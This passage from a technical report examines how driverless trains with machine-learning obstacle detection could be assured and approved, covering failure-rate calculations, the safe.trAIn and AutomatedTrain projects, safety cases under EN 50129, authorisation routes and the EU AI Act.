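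Designers can preserve more evidence by separating the parts that change often from those that protect against accidents. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem might keep a car's overall failure rate roughly constant while its learned software develops. On a train, automatic train protection could do this for speeding. Its service hours would still count as evidence after updates to the driving software, as long as the updates do not change its inputs. No comparable subsystem exists for obstacles, because whatever checks the track must recognise what is on it.

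## Assuring obstacle detection that relies on machine learning

Engineers usually use machine learning to recognise obstacles. They give a neural network thousands of labelled images, and a training program adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels, so nobody writes rules for what a person or a fallen tree looks like. The software on the train then only multiplies, adds and compares numbers. It can do this correctly and still classify a person in a dark coat as empty track, because the mistake lies in the parameters and the training examples, not in the code.

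### Where the rail standards stop

The techniques in EN 50716 are mostly designed to find programming mistakes. Tracing each requirement to a piece of code does not work for a neural network, since no line of code corresponds to "detect a person lying between the rails". Measuring how much of the code the tests ran also helps little, because a single image passes through almost the whole network. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, also treats such coverage measures as inapplicable.

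They add that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, and that railways use AI only where safety does not depend on it. Suppose a detector finds 99% of obstacles and a train meets one large object in 1,000 hours. The detector would miss 10^-5 objects per hour, narrowly failing SIL 1. To reach even the least strict end of SIL 4, it could miss only one object in 100,000.

Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, cite a finding that the rail standards of the time expressly forbade AI components above SIL 1. They argue that lifting the ban would not be enough, because the safety of a trained function also depends on whether its training data are complete and unbiased, and the standards gave no guidance on judging that. According to Zeller and Schnitzer's *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025), the newer EN 50716 describes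 the challenges of AI only in abstract terms, in an annex. CENELEC's 2026 draft amendment would not change the standard's technical requirements. Suppliers therefore still have to work out case by case how a trained network could fulfil a SIL, as safe.trAIn (2025), a German research project on driverless regional trains, pointed out.

### What other standards add

Several newer documents deal with parts of the problem. The table is based on accounts by Haxthausen, Zeller, Lefebvre Renard and their colleagues, and on VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025), which announced the two German specifications.

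| Document | Contribution | Gap for a driverless train |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Treats a missed object as a hazard even when no part has failed | Covers road vehicles only |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Structure for the safety case of a whole autonomous product, including perception | No target failure rates |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Life cycle for AI in road vehicles, from choice of method and data to safety analysis and testing | No safety requirements that the AI must meet |
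| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Advice on AI in safety functions, such as monitoring it in operation | Advice only; a fuller specification, TS 22440, is in preparation |
| DIN DKE SPEC 99002 (2025) | Common terms for AI in railways | No assurance method |
| DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025) | Method for specifying the conditions in which a railway AI system may operate | No measure of how well it must perform in them |

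Under EN 50129, a supplier can use redundancy to reduce only random hardware failures. As Gleirscher and colleagues read UL 4600, a safety case may also include mistakes caused by imperfect training, so a supplier can argue that a second detector will catch what the first one misses. Haxthausen and colleagues concluded that autonomous freight trains, metros and trams could be certified on this basis. They excluded high-speed passenger trains because they knew of no technology that detects obstacles reliably above 120 km/h.

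Aviation has no finished standard for machine learning either. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working on one (ARP6983/ED-324) since 2019. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting documents due in mid-2027. A railway supplier looking for a model to copy in late 2026 therefore has drafts and advice, but no accepted way to work out a trained network's failure rate.

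### A calculated rate for a camera system

Gleirscher and colleagues, including Haxthausen and Peleska, tried to calculate such a rate for a freight train running at up to 120 km/h. They set a target of 10^-7 missed obstacles per hour, reasoning that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They associate this figure with SIL 3, although it is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

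Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes whenever the three modules disagree. The earlier calculation used a 4% miss rate per channel and two demands in 24 hours. At those rates, a single module would miss 1.3×10^-4 obstacles per hour, more than a thousand times the target. Three independent modules together would miss 3.4×10^-10 per hour, almost 300 times better than the target.

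Gleirscher and colleagues chose 4% from a plausible range of 2% to 10%, and wrote that published results did not support a figure below 2%. The table extends the calculation to the whole range and adds a case in which 1% of each module's misses affect all three modules.

| Misses per channel | Misses per module | Three independent modules, per hour | With 1% of misses shared, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
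| 2% | 0.04% | 5.3×10^-12 | 3.3×10^-7 |
| 4% | 0.16% | 3.4×10^-10 | 1.3×10^-6 |
| 10% | 1% | 8.3×10^-8 | 8.4×10^-6 |

Whether the system meets its target depends far more on the modules' independence than on how good the cameras or networks are. If the modules are independent, a channel that misses one obstacle in ten is good enough, but if they share one miss in a hundred, even the best channel in the range falls short. At a channel miss rate of 4%, the system meets its target only if the modules share no more than about one miss in 1,340.

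Sharing within a module does much less harm. If 1% of a channel's misses also affected the other channel in the module, the module would miss about 0.2% of obstacles instead of 0.16%.

### Testing for shared misses

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that the channels' independence needs evidence, so they propose a statistical test. Both channels of a module examine the same images, and an algorithm identifies the pixels in each image that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related, by comparing how often combinations occur with how often they would occur by chance. If the sets are related, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure.

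This test does not show whether two channels will fail together. They can rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey object against grey ballast, because the object is hard to see by any method. Knight and Leveson found the same with programs that contained different mistakes but failed on the same inputs. The test could also reject two good channels, since both should rely on pixels on the left when a person stands on the left of the picture. Even the pixels it compares may be the wrong ones, because, as Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn, explanations produced after training represent a model's reasoning and may not match how it reached its answer.

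Comparing the misses directly would be better, but it takes a lot of data. Suppose engineers show 10,000 obstacles to three modules that share 1% of their misses. Each module misses about 16, and all three miss the same obstacle 0.16 times on average. The engineers would have an 85% chance of seeing no triple miss, in which case the modules would look independent. To support the 10^-7 target with 95% confidence, they would need about 2.5 million representative obstacles without a triple miss.

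Fog, snow and sandstorms are a common cause of failure. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that its images have become uniform or noisy and to stop the train. This is reasonable for dense fog, but less so for thin fog that leaves the rails visible but hides a person 300 metres away. A low sun in line with the rails can also dazzle every forward-facing camera. Adding radar or lidar, as they and Haxthausen and colleagues recommend, would be a stronger defence than adding a third pair of cameras.

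The paper also proposes a way to look for kinds of obstacle that the network cannot recognise. Engineers first divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into groups, then draw random obstacle images until they have seen every group. Working out how many draws this takes is known as the "coupon collector's problem", after people who buy packets to complete a set. With 100 equally common groups, it takes 519 images on average. The engineers then calculate how many more images they would need to draw if there were another, unknown group. If they draw that many and every image still fits a known group, they conclude that there are no other groups.

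Gleirscher and colleagues offer this as an alternative to counting misses in a very large sample. However, to have a 95% chance of finding a hidden group that makes up one obstacle in 10,000, a tester still needs about 30,000 images, as many as the ordinary zero-failure bound requires. The method also cannot reveal a kind of obstacle that is missing from the image collection.

Recent field tests are far too small to show that a system meets these requirements. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) describes a trackside camera that recorded 97 events in a forested area in March 2026. The system correctly classified all 20 harmless events and all 77 dangerous ones, which included 42 people, 8 elephants and 12 fallen branches or other obstructions. With no misses in 77 cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 3.8%.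 A motion sensor triggered every recording, so the count also leaves out anything that failed to set it off.

### The cost of false alarms

Gleirscher and colleagues' model includes only moments when an obstacle is present or the sensor data are degraded. On a real railway the track is nearly always clear, so a detector has far more opportunities to raise a false alarm than to miss something. Tagiew therefore regards avoiding false stops as the harder computing problem and argues that false alarms must be much rarer than misses.

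A detector that examines ten images a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of them would raise 360 false alarms an hour. Tagiew cites a limit of one false emergency braking in 10,000 hours, proposed by an earlier German project called KOMPAS. To meet it, the detector could wrongly report an obstacle in only one image in 360 million. Requiring several images in a row to agree helps, but less than multiplying their error rates would suggest, because a misleading shadow stays in view from one image to the next. Waiting for five images also takes half a second, in which a train at 130 km/h travels 18 metres.

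For a fleet that runs 600,000 train-hours a year, the KOMPAS limit would allow 60 false emergency stops a year. Tagiew suggests a looser limit for the horn, one false warning in 100 hours, because a needless warning does not block the line. At that rate, the same fleet would sound the horn needlessly 6,000 times a year, or about 16 times a day, and people living near the railway might object.

Redundancy that reduces misses increases false alarms. In Gleirscher and colleagues' design, any of six channels can stop the train. If their false alarms occur separately, each channel may have only one in 60,000 hours for the whole system to stay within the KOMPAS limit. The designers could instead brake only when at least two of the three modules report an obstacle, which would remove most false alarms that come from a single module. But the train would then miss any obstacle that two modules miss:

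(2 ÷ 24) × 3 × 0.0016² ≈ 6.4×10^-7 per hour

This is more than six times the target, even if the modules are fully independent. A claim about misses is therefore incomplete without the false-alarm rate at the same settings.

The 4% miss rate in the calculation also isn't tied to a distance, unlike the measure Tagiew proposes. A channel that misses 4% of people at 100 metres may miss most of them at 500, so the figure isn't enough to determine whether the train would stop in time.

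### The safety argument in safe.trAIn

safe.trAIn took a different approach and built an argument instead of calculating a rate. Its partners included Siemens, research institutes and several inspection companies, and together they developed an obstacle detector and an example safety case for a driverless regional train. The argument starts from a list of "AI safety concerns", which are known weaknesses of AI that could make a system unsafe. For each concern, the developers must show that they have dealt with it sufficiently.

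Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, show how this works for one component, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. They divide each concern into goals and give each goal a "verifiable requirement" that is either met or not. One concern is that a network trained on computer-generated images may do worse on real ones. The requirement is

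|P(real) − P(synthetic)| ≤ ε

where P is the network's performance on each set of images and ε is the largest acceptable difference. A second requirement compares how strongly the network's internal units respond to the two kinds of image. For robustness, the network must reach a minimum score under each listed condition, such as poor light or dirt on the lens.

A team of safety, AI and railway experts chooses ε and the other thresholds. Schnitzer and colleagues concede that it may be unclear how one component's score affects the safety of the whole train, and that fixed thresholds could create false confidence. The method does not derive ε from a tolerable hazard rate. An assessor can check that a network met its thresholds, but cannot convert the result into missed obstacles per hour.

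The choice of performance measure matters because a high score can hide a failure to detect distant track. For the track network, Schnitzer and colleagues use "intersection over union", the area marked as track by both the network and the correct answer, divided by the area marked by either. On straight, level track, the image area of the part beyond a given distance shrinks with the square of that distance. If the camera sees the track from 20 metres onwards, the part beyond 400 metres makes up (20 ÷ 400)², or 0.25%, of the track's pixels. A network that missed all of that part but marked the rest perfectly would score 99.75%. Tagiew warns that this measure could mislead developers, partly because it applies to single images and not to a train's whole approach.

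Another disputed choice is leaving out deliberate attacks. In the case study, Schnitzer and colleagues judge it very unlikely that anyone would craft images to fool the train, so they do not require protection against it. Haxthausen and colleagues think that the possibility must be taken into account, and give the example of someone shining a light on a signal that is switched off. For networks, there are mathematical guarantees against small changes to an image. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe certificates of the form

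if ‖δ‖ < c, then f(x + δ) = f(x)

where x is an image, δ a change to it, c the certified limit and f(x) the network's answer. Such a certificate can show that slight noise will not make a detected person disappear. It gives no assurance about a different person in a different place, and if the network missed the original image, the certificate guarantees that it will miss the altered one too.

Zeller and Schnitzer report how far the project got with its full list of 22 concerns. For 17 of them, including inaccurate labels, lack of robustness and poor design choices, they name methods or documents that could provide the evidence. They consider one irrelevant, a change over time in what counts as an obstacle, because people will not evolve during a train's life. For the other four, the project could not demonstrate a solution:

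- the gap between synthetic and real images
- unreliable behaviour in unusual cases
- uncertainty in the network's answers
- changes in the input data after the train enters service

The project did not work on uncertainty at all, and had not yet applied existing methods for spotting changed data to its train.

All four concerns involve situations that are rare, new or poorly represented in the training data. A very low failure rate depends on how the system handles these situations, so dealing with the other 17 concerns can't compensate for these four. The list is still useful because it makes the gaps visible, which a single accuracy percentage would not. But Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that such lists may be incomplete, and dealing with every known concern would not rule out an unknown one.

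TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* gives an inspection company's view of the example safety case. The detector did not meet its functional requirements, in particular a range of 600 metres. A train braking at 1 m/s² needs that distance to stop from about 125 km/h. TÜV NORD found the general procedure suitable in principle but less mature than the one for conventional software. The procedure needed more thorough work in many places, above all to prove that the safety measures had the claimed effects.

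The project did not examine whether its development tools were fit for safety work. TÜV NORD considers this check more important for machine learning than for ordinary software, because a training tool in effect creates the function, and an error in it is harder to find. It also expects assessors of machine-learning systems to rely less on checking compliance with rules and more on expert judgement. Two competent assessors may therefore reach different verdicts on the same detector.

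### AutomatedTrain and what its trials showed

AutomatedTrain, a German project that ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42 million of public funding, had a much easier task. It automated the movement of empty trains between sidings and the stations where their service begins or ends, at no more than 40 km/h. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) describes further limits. The trains run under European train control in Full Supervision, so the detector does not have to prevent collisions between trains. The route has no level crossings, and after an obstacle stops the train, a person decides when it may restart.

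The project planned no safety function that relies on machine learning, and its engineers expected this to simplify approval. The detector compares what the sensors find with a digital map of the fixed surroundings. It treats any unexpected object on the track the same way, without trying to tell a person from a tree. The train sounds its horn, brakes normally or makes an emergency stop, depending on which zone the object is in. This design avoids the danger that a neural network will fail to recognise an unfamiliar obstacle, but the train may stop for harmless things such as a large plastic bag.

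The sensors include lidar, radar, ultrasound, and colour and infrared cameras. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *State-of-the-art environment sensor technology* (2025), this combination can "conceptually" meet SIL 1 for obstacle detection, which the programme calls a first in Europe. SIL 1 is two levels below SIL 3, the level Gleirscher and colleagues associate with their freight train.

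The project used two trains. At Siemens' test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath, a Mireo regional train automatically prepared for service, drove from a siding to a platform and returned, while its detector monitored the track and reacted to obstacles. The project's results handbook, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain*, states that the tests took place in a protected environment with a safety driver on board.

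The other train, a Class 430 from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, was first tested with obstacles at up to 20 km/h with a driver at the controls, according to *Umrüstung eines S-Bahn Elektrotriebzuges der BR 430 für das Förderprojekt AutomatedTrain* (Weinbeer, Lehnert and Hoffmann, 2026). From February 2026 it ran on the public network between Esslingen and Kirchheim. Its detector worked in "shadow mode", which meant it recorded what it detected but had no access to the train's controls. A qualified driver operated the train on every run because it was not authorised for driverless operation, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026).

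Shadow running is a good way to measure false alarms. Engineers can count how often the detector would have braked with no obstacle present, and 30,000 hours without a false alarm would support the KOMPAS limit with 95% confidence. That would take one train five years, or ten trains six months. Shadow running is less useful for measuring misses, because if a train meets one large object per 1,000 hours, 30,000 hours would provide only about 30 objects. Staged tests can supply the obstacles, as long as they resemble the ones that trains meet in service.

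The AutomatedTrain trials show that an empty train can prepare itself, drive slowly along a protected route and react to obstacles. In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, a company executive makes the broader claim that the project shows fully automated driving is feasible in open rail systems. But the only runs on the open network had a driver, and the results handbook gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate.

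### How limits make a claim provable

AutomatedTrain's limits make it less impressive but much easier to assure. The safety claim applies only within the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it may operate.

Speed has the largest effect because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The stopping distances in the table are for a deceleration of 1 m/s² with no delay before braking. The last column shows how wide, in sixtieths of a degree, a person 50 cm across appears at the stopping distance.

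| Speed | Stopping distance | Apparent width of a person |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 24 m | 71 |
| 40 km/h | 62 m | 28 |
| 80 km/h | 247 m | 7.0 |
| 120 km/h | 556 m | 3.1 |
| 160 km/h | 988 m | 1.7 |

A train at 40 km/h does not need to detect a person until they appear nine times as wide, and cover about 80 times as many pixels, as they do when a train at 120 km/h must detect them. The detector also has to locate the object correctly, because the right reaction depends mainly on where the object is, as Pucks and Schulz explain in *Lokalisierungsmethoden für die vollautomatisierte Zugfahrt*. An error of a tenth of a degree shifts an object sideways by 11 cm at 62 metres but by a metre at 600, which could make a person on the track appear to be safely beside it.

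Restricting the route can remove whole types of accident. Tagiew reports that people struck by moving trains accounted for 64.5% of railway deaths in the EU in 2021, excluding suicides, and accidents at level crossings for 34.3%. A route without level crossings avoids almost all collisions with cars, so the detector can be designed mainly to detect people. *Umfeldwahrnehmung für fahrerlose Bereit- und Abstellfahrten* (2025) says AutomatedTrain's design has this focus, and notes that trackside equipment can protect level crossings. Curves can also reduce the detection range required. If sensors could never see more than 600 metres along a line, Tagiew would not require a longer range, though the train may have to run more slowly.

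Testing becomes practical with fewer types of obstacle and a less demanding target. Suppose a railway allowed the detector to miss obstacles as often as SIL 1 allows unsafe hardware failures, between 10^-6 and 10^-5 per hour. If the train met one obstacle per 1,000 hours, the detector could miss between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Showing this with 95% confidence would take between 300 and 3,000 staged encounters without a miss. At ten minutes each, 3,000 encounters would take 500 hours. The 3 million encounters needed for a target of 10^-9 per hour would take 57 years of testing around the clock.

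How often a train meets obstacles matters just as much. Staff often walk across the tracks in a depot. If a train met someone every ten hours, even the least strict failure rate in SIL 1 would allow only one miss in 10,000 encounters, and the test would need 30,000 encounters. A railway could reduce that number by keeping staff away from the tracks while driverless trains are moving.

Weather restrictions are harder to enforce, because the train has to detect when conditions change. Suppose a detector misses one person in 10,000 in clear weather and half of all people in dense fog, and that 1% of encounters happen in such fog. Overall it misses about one person in 200. If the rules forbid driverless running in fog and a monitor detects 99% of the foggy cases, the miss rate falls to about one in 6,700. A third of the remaining misses happen in fog that the monitor failed to detect. The monitor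 is therefore also a safety function, and needs its own safety target and evidence that it meets it.

A train also needs a fallback mode for when it leaves its permitted conditions. Haxthausen and colleagues propose four modes: normal autonomous running, autonomous running with restrictions such as a lower speed, remote control, and manual driving by someone who boards the train. Engineers can program the changes between modes without machine learning and certify them under existing rail standards. But every change to manual driving needs a driver who can get to the train, so a railway with frequent fog might not reduce its staff by much.

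Shorter exposure also makes false alarms more tolerable. If each of 100 trains spends half an hour a day on depot runs, the fleet uses the detector for about 18,000 hours a year. At one false emergency stop per 100 hours, that would mean about 180 stops a year, compared with 6,000 if the same trains used the detector in all-day service. On depot runs there are also no passengers on board to delay, though someone has to spend time releasing the train after each stop.

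Railways can then widen the conditions one at a time, for example by raising the speed or adding a level crossing. Each step needs new evidence, including the step of using machine learning. DLR's *RemODtrAIn project launch* announces a project that will combine remote control with AI-based obstacle detection in depots, with tests in daily operation on the Berlin S-Bahn and validation on the vehicle planned for 2028.

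## Safety case, independent assessment and authorisation

Before passengers can board a driverless train, someone outside the supplier's company has to accept the evidence for the train's failure rates, which the supplier presents in a safety case. Safety cases spread after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations and moved regulation from prescription towards safety cases, according to Europe's Rail's *Compendium on safety and interoperability* (2020). A safety case has to explain why a company's own installation is safe, and others judge the explanation, whereas prescription requires the company to follow the regulator's detailed rules.

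### The six parts of a safety case

EN 50129 divides a safety case for signalling equipment into six parts.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Definition of the system | What the equipment is, where its boundaries lie, and which versions of hardware and software it uses |
| 2. Quality management report | How the company controlled design, manufacture and changes |
| 3. Safety management report | The hazard log, the safety plan, and the checks by people independent of the designers |
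| 4. Technical safety report | Why the design is safe, including the failure-rate calculations |
| 5. Related safety cases | Other safety cases that this one relies on, and their conditions |
| 6. Conclusion | The claim that the equipment is safe enough if its users meet the stated conditions |

Part 4 contains most of the engineering evidence. In it, the supplier has to show that the equipment works correctly when it has no faults, stays safe when parts fail, and withstands outside influences such as heat and electrical interference. It also lists the conditions of use and the results of safety qualification tests, in which the equipment runs under service conditions before full acceptance.

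The 2026 edition, published in Britain by BSI as *BS EN 50129:2026*, has a separate clause on the safety report for Basic Integrity functions. This could matter for the module that drives the train, because its designers assumed that Basic Integrity would be enough.

The draft text of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) defines a safety case as a documented demonstration that a product complies with its specified safety requirements. This is narrower than demonstrating that the product is safe, because a speed monitor could meet all its requirements even if they left out trains rolling backwards.

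### From a product to a particular line

Suppliers write safety cases at three levels. A generic product safety case covers a product, such as a speed-monitoring computer, regardless of which railway buys it. A generic application safety case covers a type of use, such as a metro train protection system built around that computer. A specific application safety case covers one line, including its gradients, track data and installation work.

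This saves assessors from examining the same computer again for every line. It also limits cross-acceptance, in which one country's authority accepts a product that another's has already accepted. BSI's text allows this only for generic products and generic applications. Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR) lets applicants refer to generic safety cases but requires a current application-specific one for stages 4, 5 and 6 of its process. A supplier with an accepted generic safety case for an obstacle detector would still have to show that the detector suits the line's speeds, curves and weather.

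### Tying a rate to its evidence

Suppose a supplier claims that a two-channel speed monitor fails unsafely at most once in 10^9 hours. The monitor tests itself fully only when it starts up. The supplier makes the claim checkable by breaking it into smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What has to stay true in service |
|---|---|---|
| Each channel fails at most 4×10^-6 times an hour | Parts list and field failure data | The equipment cabinet stays below 40°C |
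| No fault in a channel stays hidden for more than 24 hours | Tests in which engineers insert faults and restart the monitor | The operator restarts the monitor every day |
| At most one channel failure in 20,000 makes both channels wrong in the same way | Common-cause analysis of power supplies, wiring and insulation | Maintenance staff keep the two power supplies separate |
| The team controlled design and software mistakes as SIL 4 requires | Verification, validation and assessment reports | The track data are correct |

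With the two-channel formula given earlier, the first three claims lead to

2 × (4×10^-6)² × 24 + 4×10^-6 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 9.7×10^-10 per hour

This is just inside the target. The fourth claim concerns systematic failures, so it adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose the operator starts leaving trains switched on all week so that they are ready sooner in the morning. A fault can then stay hidden for 168 hours, and the rate of unsafe failures rises to 5.6×10^-9 per hour. For the example fleet of 100 trains, the expected number over 30 years rises from 0.017 to 0.10. The components are as reliable as before, and the supplier's calculation is still correct for the use the supplier described.

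### How conditions of use get lost

The daily restart is a condition of use, or safety-related application condition. The monitor's supplier cannot restart the trains itself, so it passes the condition on in the generic product safety case. The company that builds the train protection system can fulfil some conditions, for instance by fitting a fan to the cabinet, and passes on the others. The specific application safety case then has to show that the railway fulfils the rest, including the restart, which by then may be one line in an operating manual.

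Railways increasingly build signalling systems from different suppliers' modules, which makes clear safety boundaries between the modules more important. *Safety-related Application Conditions* (Bitsch and Gough, 2012) describes how conditions of use can set those boundaries and how the signalling supplier Thales manages these conditions across its departments.

A condition can get lost at any handover. The designer knows the failure rate depends on the restart, but a depot manager who reads only "restart every 24 hours" may take it for a housekeeping rule. A new timetable or maintenance contractor can break the condition years after the assessor's last visit. Mistakes are also more likely when there are many conditions. If a line uses 12 products with 40 conditions each, and staff handle 99% of the conditions correctly, they will still get about five of the 480 wrong.

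Suppliers also have a reason to write too many conditions, because each one moves some responsibility to the customer. Bitsch, Feucht and Gough (2009), in *Safety-Related Application Conditions*, warn that using such conditions can easily cause difficulties, and their subtitle describes a balance between safety relevance and "handicaps for applications". A condition that staff cannot realistically follow is dangerous, because the safety case assumes that they do.

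Changing the design is often better than relying on a condition of use. For example, a monitor that tests itself every hour would not need a daily restart. If a condition has to remain, the project team should record the reason for it, who must fulfil it and how to check that they do. Somebody then has to review the record whenever the equipment, timetable or contractor changes.

### Who signs what

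EN 50129 describes the evidence that a supplier must provide, but does not define an approval process for the authorities. CENELEC distinguishes between safety acceptance, which the final user gives, and safety approval, which an authority gives once the product meets conditions set in advance. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), an independent assessment must come before the application for approval, and the assessor may add conditions of operation.

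| Role | What they sign | What they do not check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The safety case, and usually the declaration that the equipment meets EU requirements | How staff actually use the equipment years later |
| Operator or infrastructure manager | As proposer of a change, a declaration that all identified hazards are under acceptable control | The details of the supplier's code and circuits |
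| Independent safety assessor | A report on whether the equipment meets its safety requirements and suits its purpose | Every calculation and line of code, since assessors work largely from samples |
| CSM-RA assessment body | A report on whether the proposer managed the risks properly and reached suitable results | Compliance with each technical specification |
| Notified body | Certificates that a subsystem meets the EU's technical specifications | Hazards that the specifications do not cover |
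| Authorising authority | Permission to market a vehicle or put trackside equipment into service | The engineering in detail; it checks whether the file is complete, relevant and consistent |

None of these people measures the failure rate. The assessor can confirm that the supplier calculated 9.7×10^-10 correctly and followed the SIL 4 process, but has no more operating hours than the supplier. A hazard that nobody listed can also go undetected at every stage, because each later check starts from the hazard log or a published specification.

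Under the CSM-RA, the proposer decides whether to accept a change, and the assessment body cannot veto that decision. A proposer who disagrees with part of the body's report must justify and document the disagreement. Europe's Rail notes that the law defines each party's responsibilities and that nobody can subcontract them. An operator therefore remains responsible for running the railway safely even if the report is favourable.

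CENELEC defines independence as freedom from involvement in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity. One company may still hold several of the assessment roles on a project, partly because the CSM-RA discourages duplicate work. This is cheaper, but the signatures then provide less assurance than they appear to. Two assessors who each overlook one mistake in ten will both miss one in 100 if they work independently, but if they rely on the same hazard log, both are likely to miss any hazard it omits.

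### The route for a main-line train

A new type of train for the EU's main lines needs a vehicle authorisation. Tagiew and Balaji list the four requirements in Article 21(3) of the interoperability directive. The train's subsystems must meet the EU's essential requirements, be compatible with one another and be safely integrated into the vehicle, and the vehicle must be compatible with the network. The usual route has five steps:

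1. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, works out which requirements apply and can discuss its plans with the authority early on.
2. A notified body checks the train against the EU's technical specifications, and a designated body checks it against any national rules.
3. For safety matters that those rules do not cover, the applicant follows the CSM-RA and obtains a report from an assessment body.
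4. The applicant signs declarations of verification and submits the file through an online one-stop shop. The EU Agency for Railways decides if the train will run in several countries. For a single country, the applicant can choose the national safety authority instead.
5. The authority decides within four months of receiving all the relevant information.

Tagiew and Balaji classify an obstacle detector as on-board control-command and signalling equipment. The EU specification for that equipment requires a CSM-RA assessment but sets no performance requirements for detecting obstacles, so the notified body has little to check the detector against. The safety case therefore depends mostly on the proposer's risk assessment and on the body that reviews it.

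Trackside equipment has a separate authorisation process. National safety authorities authorise the energy, infrastructure and trackside signalling subsystems in their own countries, under a rule quoted in Ricardo's *Safety Management*. The EU agency also reviews plans for trackside European train control before the project goes to tender, to make sure trains from different suppliers will work with it.

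Vehicle authorisation alone does not permit a train to run without a driver on a particular line. The operator must also check that the train suits the route and manage the change to driverless running under its own safety certificate. The infrastructure manager may have to change its rules too, for example on how signallers communicate with a train that has nobody in the cab.

### Metros under national rules

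The interoperability directive does not apply to metros, so each country decides who accepts them. In France, the project submits safety files at successive stages, an approved independent organisation evaluates them, and the prefect, the national government's local representative, authorises service. In Germany, a technical supervisory authority in each federal state approves metros under the national tramway regulations.

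IEC 62267 is a common starting point for these authorities. It covers only the safeguards that make up for the missing driver or attendant on automated trains running on an exclusive guideway. For people falling onto the track, for example, a railway might fit platform doors or a system that detects the fall and stops the train. The transport authority chooses the safeguards through a hazard analysis of its own line, and the safety authority decides whether they are enough. The standard does not set a failure rate for each one.

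A metro's single authority can consider the trains, platforms, fences and control room together. Main-line authorities must approve a train that may run on many routes, over track that another organisation maintains. Assessing the whole metro together makes it easier to count the protection from a barrier such as a platform door, but the resulting safety case is harder to reuse elsewhere.

### Washington and Los Angeles

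Two American cities are considering full automation, according to *The transit world is where innovation goes to die*, an October 2026 Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Officials in Washington have advanced a plan to let computers fully control the Metro's Red Line. Los Angeles is conducting an environmental review of a new automated underground line through the Santa Monica Mountains. Both projects would take years and still face financial and technical hurdles.

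In the United States, state safety oversight agencies supervise transit operators, and the Federal Transit Administration certifies the states' oversight programmes. No federal agency authorises metro trains as the EU agency authorises main-line trains. For the Red Line, the main outside body is the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, which Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia set up. The commission approves Metro's safety plan, reviews the safety certification of major projects and can restrict or stop service.

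In Los Angeles, the California Public Utilities Commission would have to approve a certification plan early in the project and, before the line opens, accept a final report verifying that the operator followed the plan. In both cities the operator certifies its own system first. If the federal agency helped pay for a major project, it would also oversee the project's safety management, but its rules set no failure rate such as 10^-9 per hour. The operator usually has to put such a figure in the supplier's contract.

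The Washington commission would probably look closely at the signalling as well as the driving software. In 2009, nine people died in a Red Line collision that federal investigators blamed on a maintenance problem in the automated system that keeps trains apart. Metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, points out that the problem had nothing to do with the automatic driving system, which Metro restored on the Red Line in 2024. A driverless line would still depend on the signalling and its maintenance, though Clarke's point is a good argument for automatic driving. Washington also has to adapt stations built for trains with operators, while Los Angeles can design its new ones with platform doors.

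### What the EU AI Act requires of trains

The EU's AI Act treats an AI safety component as high-risk if the product it is part of falls under certain EU laws and needs third-party assessment. Annex I lists those laws in two sections. Section A lists laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and the Act's requirements apply directly to these products. Section B lists laws on aircraft and motor vehicles and, as item 17, the rail interoperability directive.

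In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Only Article 6(1), the new Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 now apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, though some provisions on supervised test schemes may also apply, depending on later changes to sectoral law. A supplier of obstacle detectors for main-line trains therefore does not have to comply directly with requirements in the Act such as those on training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

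Those requirements are meant to reach trains through rail law. The European Commission's *Article 106* requires the Commission to take them into account when it adopts future rail rules on AI safety components. Article 106 has applied since 27 July 2026, but the amendment's preamble gives no date for sectoral laws to incorporate such requirements, only "in due course". For machinery, the deadline is 2 August 2028. The high-risk classification for products takes effect on the same date, but it will not by itself make the Act's detailed requirements apply to trains.

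The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. Software used only for efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An obstacle detector clearly counts, while a program that advises on saving energy probably does not. A program that drives the train may count even if its purpose is punctuality, because if it failed it could start the train with the doors open.

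Article 60a lets a member state allow tests of such systems in real conditions, under a plan agreed with the national authority. The tests must still comply with rail law, so a company cannot use the article to avoid vehicle authorisation. The Act's high-risk rules appear not to cover metros, because the rail directive excludes them and the Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components for road traffic but not for railways.

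### Safety cases for driverless cars

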